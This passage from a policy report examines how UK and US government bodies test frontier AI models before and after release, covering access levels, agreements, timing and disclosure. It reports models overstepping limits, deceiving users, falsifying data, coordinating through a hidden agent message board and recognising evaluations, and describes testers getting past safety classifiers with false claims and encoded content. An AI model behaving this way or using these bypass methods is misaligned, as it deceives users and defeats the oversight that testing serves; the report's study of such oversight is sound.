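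*Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (Oxford Martin School, 2026) says British access to frontier AI rests on commercial relationships that others can alter or withdraw. The researchers were mainly concerned with using the models, but AISI depends on the same companies for testing.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a different kind of body, modelled on FINRA, the American securities industry's self-regulatory organisation. According to MINT Research's *Regulation and Governance* (2026), the industry would fund the body, but most of its board would be independent and the government would oversee it. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, so the selection problem would remain during that stage. Later, the body's approval could become a condition of selling a model. Such a condition would carry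 more weight in the United States than in Britain, because few developers could do without American customers.

### Developers that take no part

The evidence of regular cooperation with AISI is limited to three companies. As far as the public can tell, other developers have either signed agreements only with the US government or stayed outside both systems.

| Developer | British testing before release | US arrangements in 2026 |
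|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic | Yes, according to Narayan | Testing agreements |
| Microsoft | Not among the companies Narayan named | Testing agreement |
| xAI | Government will not say | Testing agreement |
| Meta | Government will not say | August review process leaves out open models |
| Chinese developers | No known access | No known access before release |

Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the American government made agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May, when officials also said they had updated those with OpenAI and Anthropic. In August the administration settled on a review process that covers only closed models, which their developers tightly control. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) contrasted these with the open models that Meta and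 Nvidia are developing. Users can download open models and run them on their own computers.

Open models are easier for governments to test after release, because testers can download them without asking anyone. They are also harder to correct, since a developer can't recall copies people already have. A warning before release is therefore especially valuable for these models, and the American process doesn't provide one.

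The same difficulty applies to Chinese developers, which publish many of the strongest open models. CAISI can test a Chinese model once it is available, and may learn a great deal about its abilities. But it can't ask the developer's engineers what they noticed during training, and it learns nothing about models the company keeps for itself. Narayan told the committee that Britain has no legal reach over open models from China. Narayan argued that Britain therefore could not rely on testing alone and also had to make its infrastructure and society more resilient.

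## What testers are given: model versions, time and information

A developer chooses which version of a model to send to testers, how long they may use it and what to tell them about it, so the testers can know far less about the model than the developer's own staff do. Premise 2 holds only if the developer shares its internal findings or gives the testers enough access to find the same problems themselves.

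### Levels of access

Specialists in AI auditing classify access by how much of a system an outsider can examine. With black-box access, a tester sends inputs to the model and reads its outputs, as a customer would. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the score that a safety filter gives each message. White-box access covers the whole system, including the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the calculations it performs to produce an answer.

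*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) adds "outside-the-box" access, meaning information about how the developer built and uses the system, such as code, documentation and findings from internal evaluations.

| Access | What the tester gets | What the tester can find |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Behaviour that appears during the test |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as filter scores | Near misses, and the reasons an attack failed |
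| White-box | Weights and internal calculations | Abilities that ordinary prompts don't bring out |
| Outside-the-box | Documents and the developer's own results | Problems that staff have already seen |

Suppose testers receive the model from the invented case, which looks for ways around its restrictions when it can't finish a task. With black-box access, they will notice this behaviour only if it occurs during their test. If they can also read the model's reasoning, they may see it consider and reject a workaround. White-box access would let them train the model further to draw out the behaviour, or search its internal calculations for patterns that accompany it. With outside-the-box access, they could read the engineers' notes.

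The 2024 paper argues that black-box access is too limited for a rigorous audit, because many techniques require the weights, the internal calculations or the ability to train the model further. Developers have good reason to be careful about giving such access, since anyone who copies the weights would have a working copy of the model.

Safeguards are a separate matter. A developer can switch off a model's safeguards for a test and still allow only black-box access to it.

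### What the American agreements provide

The memoranda that CAISI signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 provide for access to major new models before and after release, and for joint research on measuring and reducing risks, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as not legally binding.

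When CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, it also renegotiated its two older agreements to reflect instructions from the Commerce Secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships now "reflect updated MOUs". NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, does not reproduce the terms but gives some idea of what testers receive.

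Developers "frequently" give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. These versions help testers measure what a model can do, but testers also need the protected version to judge the safeguards that customers will get.

The agreements also support testing in classified settings, where staff can compare a model's answers with secret knowledge about weapons. Evaluators from other parts of government may take part, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies, regularly gives feedback.

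By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. The total seems to combine tests before and after release. NIST did not say how long the tests took or how much access CAISI had, so a few days of automated questions and a month of expert attacks may each count as one evaluation.

NIST added that the agreements "support information-sharing", without saying who must share what. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers usually grant outsiders non-public access through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can also influence an assessment's timing and scope.

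### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June 2026. Section 3 created a second route for government access, to models with advanced hacking abilities. It would not cover a model that deceives its operators but is mediocre at hacking.

The order gave three departments 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process that measures models' hacking ability and sets the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The departments were the Treasury, the Department of Defense (which the order calls the Department of War), acting through the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Department of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

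The wording leaves some doubt about who sets the threshold and who applies it. The departments must determine the threshold, but the next sentence gives "such a determination" to the Director of the NSA, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and the head of CISA. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* took this to mean that the NSA sets the threshold. It could also mean that the NSA Director decides whether a particular model has crossed the threshold, or that the Director does both. CAISI makes no decision under any of these readings, and the section mentions its parent agency, NIST, only as a body to consult.

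The same departments had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer could ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. The developer could also give the government access to a covered model for "up to 30 days" before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and could help choose those partners. The section does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

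The 30 days therefore come before release to selected partners, which may be earlier than the public launch. In the invented case, the public launch is on day 150. If trusted partners received the model two weeks earlier, on day 136, the government could have it from day 106, 14 days sooner than in the original example. The company's staff would still have known about the problem for 106 days by then. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer could offer five and still comply with the order. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware.

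The administration finished the framework in August but had not published it by mid-October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). People familiar with the discussions told Solender and Curi that officials had encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release, not early versions.

This preference makes sense if the aim is to check the product customers will use, because a developer may change a model's training and safeguards until shortly before launch. A test of an early version can miss problems that appear later, or find problems the developer has since fixed. But late access is bad for early warning, and the officials' advice makes less use of the order's provision that would allow a developer to approach the government while a model is still in development.

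### What British testers have received

The fullest accounts of the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) access come from the developers. In September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each described their work with AISI and CAISI. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirmed that both companies had provided "in-depth model access", including non-public tools and details of safeguards.

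Anthropic gave the testers versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, so they could develop an attack against an unprotected model, then refine it against stronger defences. It also gave them early versions of its classifiers, or safety filters, and let them see the scores these produced. An attacker normally learns only whether an attempt worked, but a tester who sees the scores can tell when a failed attempt came close and improve it.

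Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists several weaknesses that government testers found with this help. For example, they got past an early classifier by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the material. They also encoded harmful exchanges so that the usual detection methods missed them, and Anthropic restructured its safeguards in response.

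OpenAI's arrangements with AISI were similar. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), AISI received unreleased prototypes of safeguards, "helpful-only" models with certain guardrails removed, and the company's internal policy on biological misuse. AISI could read the reasoning of the models OpenAI uses as safety monitors. OpenAI turned off selected protections so that testers could examine the others separately, and disabled the system that bans suspicious accounts.

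Filter scores and a monitor's reasoning count as grey-box access, and policies and design documents count as outside-the-box access. Neither company mentioned giving testers access to its models' weights or internal calculations. The companies' own accounts describe successful projects and mostly concern safeguards, where developers have an obvious interest in outside help, so they don't show that AISI gets the same access for every model or kind of test.

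Other developers have promised access in more general terms. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) described a research agreement to share proprietary models, data and ideas with AISI. In May 2026, AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft that covers tests of high-risk abilities and safeguards.

### How long testers have

The time outside reviewers get before a release ranges from less than a week to more than 20 business days. Some get no access until the model is on sale.

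At the speed of AISI's first-year tests, the first two stages would fit within the American order's 30 days. If a third stage took three weeks, the test would take 35 to 49 days, longer than the order allows. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, warned in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the review might be too short to identify potential risks.

Longer collaborations have produced good results. AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The teams met about once a week. AISI probed a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI tried again. This work led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI deliberately did not tie the work to one launch and concluded that ongoing collaboration can go deeper than a single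 pre-release test.

CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites and software for its user, shows how extra time can help testers find attacks. Early access helped CAISI's staff understand how the system worked, but they carried out their attacks later, on the released version. They found two security flaws and at first thought an attacker could not exploit them. After further analysis, they combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent to create an attack that worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI might never have found the attack if it had stopped work on launch day. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

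In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the AI Security Institute had already suggested testing at intervals throughout a model's life. Tests might take place when a model in training overtakes the best existing one, when a developer adds a major feature such as web search, and when outside researchers discover a new way to bring out a model's abilities. The first would give testers access well before a launch, and perhaps around the time the developer's own staff start to notice something.

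### Whether developers must share their own findings

None of the published agreements requires a developer to give testers its own test results, incident logs or staff concerns. Three British memoranda, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) signed with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2025, are public in full. All three are voluntary and "not legally binding".

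DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) comes closest to creating a duty to share internal findings. The company promises AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier models and "enhanced technical information exchange" on subjects that include "emerging security risks", which could cover an internal finding. But the memorandum doesn't specify any documents the company must hand over, any event that would require disclosure, or any deadline.

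The other two are weaker. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), cooperation "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) provides for the company and AISI to continue their research on the abilities and security risks of AI systems, but contains no access terms.

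These memoranda also cover other subjects, such as public services and scientific research, and they don't affect any binding agreements, so more detailed terms may exist elsewhere. Anthropic mentioned its "respective agreements" with CAISI and AISI when it described their tests, and one of these could contain an undisclosed duty. If the 2024 American memoranda contained such a duty, the government could not have enforced it in court.

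Japan's AI Safety Institute has an agreement with Anthropic too. Japan AISI's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025) describes it as an exchange of information and best practices on methods of evaluating models. This is useful, but the institute could learn how Anthropic tests its models without learning what those tests found.

Executive Order 14409 gives the government access to models but doesn't mention developers' own findings. Officials may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". The order also set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies can coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities. A developer could use it to report that its model had found a flaw in a hospital's software, but the clearinghouse has no stated role in collecting reports that the model itself misbehaved.

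Solender and Curi reported that the August framework requires detailed logs of who has access to a model during the review. An incident log, which records what a model did, would be far more useful to someone looking for warning signs.

Officials can always ask companies what they have found. The Congressional Research Service expected that companies taking part might face more probing questions about their models' design, training data and "red-teaming results" (the results of their own simulated attacks). A direct question makes it harder for a company to stay silent, but officials have to know what to ask about, and a company taking part voluntarily can decline to answer. At OpenAI in the summer of 2026, even some senior staff could not have given a full answer about the agents' message board.

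In September, six companies also signed a White House commitment on independent audits and "robust internal controls". The commitment is voluntary, as the headline of Duball's article reflects: *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Auditors might well see internal findings, but they would not necessarily pass them to CAISI.

Developers sometimes share findings without being required to. Anthropic gave government testers "documented vulnerabilities" and reports on its safeguards, and wrote that this helped them focus on promising areas "rather than searching blindly for weaknesses". This is the clearest public example of a company telling testers about problems it already knew about. OpenAI's account mentions nothing equivalent, although its staff could have shared a good deal in their weekly meetings with AISI. Both examples concern safeguards, and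 neither company reported giving testers its engineers' observations of odd behaviour in daily use.

A company may have legitimate reasons for withholding such material. Incident logs can reveal how it trains its models or where its security is weak, and the Congressional Research Service noted that a government collection of sensitive details could attract attackers. Brundage and colleagues nevertheless think auditors should have access to internal records and interviews with staff. To limit leaks, they suggest showing some material only to part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

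### What testers can find for themselves

If skilled testers could rediscover most internal findings, the lack of a duty to share them would matter less. Government testers have some advantages over a developer's staff. They know about weapons and intelligence work, have no product to launch, and can set up conditions that the developer never tried.

AISI's tests of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 support this view. The institute gave the models internet access and turned off important cyber safeguards. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the models then took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The models sent deceptive emails and tried to manipulate the people who maintain real software projects. AISI said that the 19 actions came from a few connected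 behaviours, and its researchers still did not fully understand why the models had turned to real targets.

AISI received Mythos 5 before its June launch but, according to Charlie Maynard, had time to produce only interim results. A longer test might have uncovered the behaviour before launch. But AISI may not have tried this exercise by then, in which case more time alone would not have helped.

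Testers can rediscover a weak safeguard more easily than other kinds of problem, because they can attack it as often as they like and see at once whether an attack has worked. Dangerous abilities are harder to find, and tendencies that appear rarely or only in certain circumstances are the hardest.

If a behaviour appears independently in a fraction *p* of tasks, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* tasks is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a behaviour that appears once in 10,000 tasks, testers who run 1,000 tasks have about a 10% chance of seeing it. The developer's staff, who might run 100,000 tasks in a few months of ordinary work, would almost certainly see it. Testers who saw no incidents in 1,000 tasks could say with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about 3 in 1,000, which is 30 times the true rate.

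Experts who question a model by hand make far fewer attempts. AISI wrote in its first-year account that it usually tried each scenario only once in such tests.

Information can make up for a shortage of time. If the company told testers which circumstances tend to produce the behaviour, and it appeared in one task in 100 under those circumstances, 300 tasks would give them a 95% chance of seeing it. Testers can sometimes guess the circumstances without help, as AISI may have done in July, but if they guess wrong, running more of the same tests won't help much.

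The message board inside OpenAI would have been especially hard for testers to rediscover. OpenAI's researchers later traced it to early May, according to Nolan, who cites a report of their conference talk. Agents struggling with security tasks had begun leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository, and over time they began sharing partial exploits and handing tasks to one another. To reproduce this, testers would have needed many agents, a shared place for them to write and enough time for the habit to develop. An AISI test that gave each agent a fresh, separate computer might not have produced a message board even if it had run for a month.

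## Whether testers see models in internal use

The agents that wrote on the message board inside OpenAI were doing the company's own work. Premise 3 holds only if government testers see models being used this way, including models that never go on sale.

Testers see some unreleased models. It is much harder to establish whether they see them early enough, because developers seldom publish the date their staff started using a model.

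### How internal use differs from release

Researchers differ on which models count as internal. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) includes only models that nobody outside the developer can use. It was written mostly by researchers at Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) includes any model that does work shaping the developer's AI research or infrastructure, even if customers can also use it. By this wider definition, OpenAI's hacking tests of GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 were internal use.

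Developers often run models internally with fewer safeguards than customers get. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, give the example of "helpful-only" models. A company may accept the extra risk because it knows who its users are and controls the computers they work on. This difference need not prevent testing, since OpenAI has also given helpful-only models to AISI.

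Permissions are harder to reproduce in a test. A customer usually reaches a model through an interface that limits and records what it does. An employee may be able to change the model's standing instructions and connect it to other company systems. The model may then read private code, start training runs or direct other AI systems, with little human supervision. A developer can send AISI a copy of the model but is unlikely to send the code, passwords and networks that its staff have connected to the model.

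Models also do different work inside the company. Kwon and Casper report that AI was writing about 90% of Anthropic's code by the time of their paper, according to the company's chief executive. They describe internal use as "upstream" of release, because models that help with research affect how quickly the next models arrive and how they behave. Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview covers some of the ways this could go wrong, such as a model tampering with the training data of future models. Anthropic judged the overall risk from misaligned behaviour to be very low, but higher than for its earlier models.

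Internal models also change more often, because engineers can retrain them whenever they like, while customers want a product that behaves the same way from week to week. A tester who asks for "the model" may therefore receive one of several versions, and staff may have switched to another before the test ends.

### The argument that release is too late

Stix and colleagues argue that the world's most advanced AI systems will first run inside the companies that build them. Those companies have a strong reason to do this, because AI researchers are scarce and expensive, and a model that does researchers' work could help build a better model. A leading company could extend its lead this way. It might then keep its best models from customers to avoid helping competitors, and some models might never be used outside the company. If governments concentrate on release, they will see such models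 late or never, which Stix and colleagues call "a serious blind spot".

Their report is mostly about systems more advanced than those of early 2025, and they acknowledge that outsiders knew little about how companies used models internally. Events in 2026 support part of the argument. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to a small number of partners, mainly because of its hacking ability. Two months later, the company released a model of similar strength to the public, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported. Evidently it still wanted very much to sell a strong model. So far, a developer's main models seem to stay out of testers' view for weeks or months rather than permanently, but research prototypes may well never leave the company.

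Kwon and Casper reach a similar conclusion by comparing laws and proposals in the European Union and the United States. They identify three gaps:

- Scope ambiguity: it can be unclear whether internal use triggers a legal duty at all. A proposed federal law on evaluating AI risk would be enforceable only once a developer released a system externally.
- Static compliance: rules tend to assume a finished product that stays the same between assessments, while internal models keep changing. Under the EU's rules, the developer decides whether a change is large enough to matter.
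- Information asymmetry: regulators can't find out for themselves which internal systems exist, what they can do or how staff use them.

The lack of information makes the other gaps harder to close. When a released model misbehaves, customers complain, researchers investigate and journalists write about it, but none of this happens with an internal model. Kwon and Casper point out that this makes oversight circular, since a regulator needs information to know where to look and can get it only by looking. They contrast AI with nuclear power, where American inspectors work on site, and with medicine, where companies send the regulator their trial plans before testing begins.

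The wording of laws may be less of an obstacle than it seems. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 legal texts and found that, in most of them, "deploy" could cover more than a public or commercial release. Legal scope also matters less for AISI and CAISI, which work by agreement and could in principle agree to a test at any time. Lack of information is a bigger obstacle, because testers can't ask for a model if they don't know it exists.

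### What developers could disclose

In April 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed a remedy, a set of questions in four categories that developers should answer about internal models. Governments could use the answers to decide what to test.

| Category | Examples of what a developer would disclose | How it could help testers |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones, and where they are much stronger | Shows which models to ask for |
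| Usage | What tasks the models do, and how long they run without human direction | Helps testers imitate the real work |
| Safety mitigations | How the company monitors the models, and whether it has tried to defeat its own monitoring | Shows how likely the company is to notice a problem |
| Governance | Who has access, which uses the company forbids, and how it plans to respond to worrying behaviour | Shows whom to question |

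Developers have reasons to resist answering questions about internal use. The answers could reveal a company's research strategy or tell competitors about a new model long before release. News that one company had moved much of its computing power to internal research might also push others to do the same. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks by publishing short summaries and giving the details to regulators and trusted outsiders in confidence. Any warning sign in those details would then reach the regulators and outsiders but not the public.

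The proposal would probably be better at revealing that a model exists than at revealing what staff have noticed about it. The example questions cover which behaviours a company monitors and how models score on tests for misalignment, but not what the monitoring has caught. OpenAI could have answered the questions in June 2026 without mentioning the message board.

The timing of reports would matter too. To limit the burden, Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers report test scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever is sooner. Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview widely on 24 February 2026. A report triggered by that update would have been due around then, but a 90-day timetable alone would have let Anthropic wait until 25 May, well after it had announced the model. Stix and colleagues propose that companies write a system card before internal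 use begins, then share it with selected staff and government agencies.

### Unreleased models that governments have tested

Governments already test models that the public can't use, which is the strongest evidence against the idea of a blind spot. CAISI has evaluated some unreleased models, and Anthropic has shared early versions of its systems with government researchers.

Claude Mythos Preview is a better documented case. The AI Security Institute (AISI) reported significant improvement on multi-step simulated cyber-attacks in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, although Anthropic had not put the model on general sale. AISI then tested a newer version and published the results on 13 May. According to Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, the newer version completed one simulated network attack in six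 of ten attempts and another, which no model had completed before, in three of ten.

AISI had therefore kept testing a model as it changed, without waiting for a public launch. The same results show how quickly a test can go out of date, because 36 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview, a newer version could do something no model had done before.

But Mythos Preview wasn't purely internal, since partner organisations were using it to find flaws in their software and Anthropic had already told the public about it. AISI's access doesn't show that a developer would offer a model it had told nobody about.

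Testers can also study the risks of internal use without being present for it. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, AISI placed the model in a simulated AI company and asked it to help with safety research. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that AISI found no instances of the model sabotaging the research. Simulation is a sensible way to examine a danger that would otherwise appear only inside a developer, but it does not show what the model has already done there.

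### How long staff had the models first

Anthropic published unusually precise dates for Claude Mythos Preview. Early signs during training suggested that the model would be very capable, and Anthropic worried that it might damage the company's own systems. For the first time, the company held a 24-hour internal alignment review before letting staff use a model widely. The model passed, and staff began using an early version on 24 February. Anthropic announced the model and published its system card 42 days later, on 7 April.

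Anthropic did not say when government organisations received the model for testing, but it was before the card appeared, because the company considered the outside results in its risk assessment. If they got the model after staff did, they waited between a few hours and 42 days. Even the full 30 days allowed by the later American executive order would have begun on 8 March, 12 days after widespread internal use started. Anthropic released Fable 5, its first model of this class for general use, on 9 June, 105 days after staff began using Mythos Preview.

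Staff learned a lot in the first 42 days. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* describes a model so reliable that Anthropic came to use it broadly, often with wider permissions and less human involvement than earlier models had. In rare cases, it took actions Anthropic found "quite concerning", usually while trying too hard to finish a difficult task. A wiki article on the card, *Claude Mythos Preview*, gives examples. In one, a user asked the model to stop one evaluation and it shut down all of them. In another, it posted internal technical material on a public website.

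Anthropic saw these incidents "in our testing and early internal use", so some may have happened before 24 February. They were internal findings until Anthropic told someone outside the company. The public learned of them on 7 April, and it is unclear whether government testers heard sooner. Anthropic's previous risk report had covered no model more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, so from 24 February to 7 April its published risk assessments did not cover the strongest model its staff were using.

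OpenAI published much less about the timing of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company paused some of the model's training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach. Astra was therefore probably in training by late July, about six weeks before its release on 3 September. Training is not the same as internal use, but OpenAI's staff did use the model before customers could, and their experience influenced the safeguards it launched with. AISI also had access to Astra before release, but how long before isn't known.

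| Model | Start of wide internal use | Government access | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | Before 7 April | 7 April, to selected partners |
| Claude Fable 5 | Not known | Before 9 June | 9 June |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not known | Before 3 September | 3 September |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Not known | None known | Cancelled in September |

Only one of the four models has a known starting date, which is too little data to say whether 42 days is typical. Anthropic was alarmed by Mythos Preview and may have tested it for longer than usual, or it may have announced the model quickly so that partners could start fixing their software. In the invented case described earlier, testers got access on day 120, but the record for Mythos Preview suggests that the real wait can be much shorter.

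OpenAI's dates also show how soon a developer starts work on its next model. OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August, six days before it released the current one. It had already built and rejected a successor by 29 September, when Constantin (2026) reported fuller results from AISI in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that never reached customers

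That successor was GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to launch in October. On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Jain described high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the task without checking back with the user. *OpenAI cancels launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after critical security issues* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Jain told the BBC the model sometimes misled users about what it was doing or acted without approval. The tests it failed included honesty tests, according to *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026).

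This was the kind of internal finding that testing is supposed to bring out. OpenAI's own tests had caught it, and the company acted on it. But the public learned of it when the Wall Street Journal reported the cancellation on 28 September, which OpenAI confirmed later that day. The company might have made an announcement even without the press report, but because there was no launch, it had no occasion to publish a system card. Jain publicly described the kind of problem OpenAI had found, but a system card would normally also have included how often the behaviour occurred and under what conditions.

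No government is publicly known to have tested GPT-6.1 Astra. American officials may have seen it, since a 30-day review before an early October launch would have started by the beginning of September. AISI is less likely to have seen it. The White House had asked for new models to be withheld from the institute, and OpenAI cancelled Astra before the first report that the White House had dropped this request.

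It is also unclear what happened to the model afterwards. Jain said that OpenAI wanted its development to be safe "no matter whether that's in the company, or when we ship it". Since the summer, OpenAI has required Astra models to pass an alignment evaluation and then go through a period of restricted use before staff can use them widely as coding agents. If GPT-6.1 Astra passed that evaluation and later failed the tests for release, the company was holding internal use to a lower standard than release. That could be reasonable, because OpenAI monitors its staff's use closely and can stop a model quickly. If the model failed the alignment evaluation, few employees may have worked with it.

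A model that sits unused on a server is no great concern to a government, but one that misleads its users while helping to write the next model's code would be a serious one. There would be no launch date to prompt outsiders to examine it. The research prototype in the Hugging Face breach also had no launch date.

### Why a test can miss what use reveals

Even if testers received a model on the first day of internal use, they might miss problems that the developer's staff would later see, partly because models increasingly recognise tests. AISI reported in December 2026 that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation. If a model suspects a test and acts on that suspicion, testers may learn little about what it would do elsewhere.

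The 96% figure makes good results harder to trust, but it doesn't mean that Mythos 5.2 was pretending, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without changing what it does. The wiki article on Mythos Preview reports a figure of about 29% of transcripts for that earlier model, but the tests and methods differed, so the two figures can't establish a trend.

OpenAI gave Apollo Research three days to test a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra. The model mentioned that it might be under evaluation in 41% of samples when it reasoned at length, and in 51% at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo saw little misbehaviour but concluded that this was not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment, given this awareness and the short testing time.

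Awareness can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. AISI gave GPT-6 Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment, where it sometimes attacked simulated software projects unrelated to the task. The model often noted that its surroundings might not be real, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only because it had recognized that nobody could be hurt, the test exaggerated the danger. But AISI pointed out that in earlier incidents, other companies' models had described real parts of their surroundings as simulated. An agent that made this mistake could do real damage.

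OpenAI tried to get closer to real conditions by replaying 54,218 coding tasks that employees had previously given to its models. It kept each conversation up to the final step and had Astra produce that step with simulated tools. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible evaluation in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 0.76% in the original work. Several different models had done the original work, so the comparison is imperfect, and OpenAI put more weight on another check. It asked a second model to pick the real record from a pair, and that model chose Astra's replay 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

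These replays were probably more realistic than anything a government tester could build, because they used the company's own code and its employees' actual requests. OpenAI's monitor flagged only 34 cases in which Astra did something a reasonable user would strongly object to, or about one task in 1,600, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. In one of Astra's cases, the model set up an automated helper and gave it far broader permissions than the job needed.

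At Astra's rate, testers who ran 1,000 tasks of this kind would have about a 47% chance of seeing at least one serious case. They would need about 4,800 tasks for a 95% chance. Testing at that scale is feasible. In one of its tests, Apollo ran 10,000 simulated research tasks and found that Astra had falsified data in 17 of them. It would be harder to obtain thousands of tasks that resemble the work inside OpenAI, because only OpenAI has the real tasks.

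Small differences in circumstances can matter as much as the number of attempts. When AISI's instructions in the hacking exercises didn't mention whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 attempts. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500. Employees write instructions with varying care, often in a hurry, so months of internal use will cover many situations that a test designer didn't think of.

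Observations from daily use can also be unreliable. In the first weeks with Mythos Preview, some of Anthropic's employees believed the model had made major research contributions by itself. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* quotes the company's later conclusion that these claims had "not held up". Worrying observations could be mistaken in the same way, and a government that received every employee's first impressions would have to sort through many false alarms. Formal tests, with fixed tasks and comparisons between models, are better for checking whether a suspicion is right.

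Tests and use therefore work best together, but a behaviour often has to appear in use before testers know to look for it. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI built a test in which agents came across a message board containing unauthorised instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in none. AISI likewise designed its new hacking exercises after models had attacked real software projects. It could do so because it knew about those attacks, some of which had happened in its own exercises. Until OpenAI disclosed the message board, AISI had no comparable reason to test how models respond to one.

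## What testers are allowed to disclose

Other researchers can now design tests based on OpenAI's message board because OpenAI published an account of it. If government testers had discovered the board during a confidential test, they might not have been allowed to describe it to anyone outside their government.

Premise 4 holds only if testers are allowed to pass on what they learn. Agreements with developers, laws on commercial and official information, and security classification can all restrict disclosure. Even testers who have permission to disclose might not do so, since officials told CAISI in June to pause its public reports.

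### Confidentiality terms

Agreements differ in how much control they give a developer over the testers' report. A confidentiality clause lists what the testers must not disclose, such as the design of a safety filter. A right of review lets the developer read a draft and object to passages. A veto prevents the testers from publishing anything without the developer's consent.

In the invented case, a confidentiality clause might let the testers warn the public that the model looks for ways around its restrictions, provided they left out how it was built. A veto would let the developer suppress the warning, and a right of review could delay it. If the developer had 30 days to review a report that was ready on day 160, the public would wait until day 190.

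Neither AISI nor CAISI has published the detailed agreements behind its tests, so the public can't tell whether any developer has a right of review or a veto. NIST didn't mention either one when it announced the American agreements of 2024 and 2026.

In its first months, AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, wrote that it aimed to publish "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive or national security-related information. It said it would keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent anyone from using them to manipulate a test. In *How the AI Safety Institute is approaching evaluations*, a summary for the trade body techUK, Buckley (2024) expected the institute to provide periodic updates but not detailed results.

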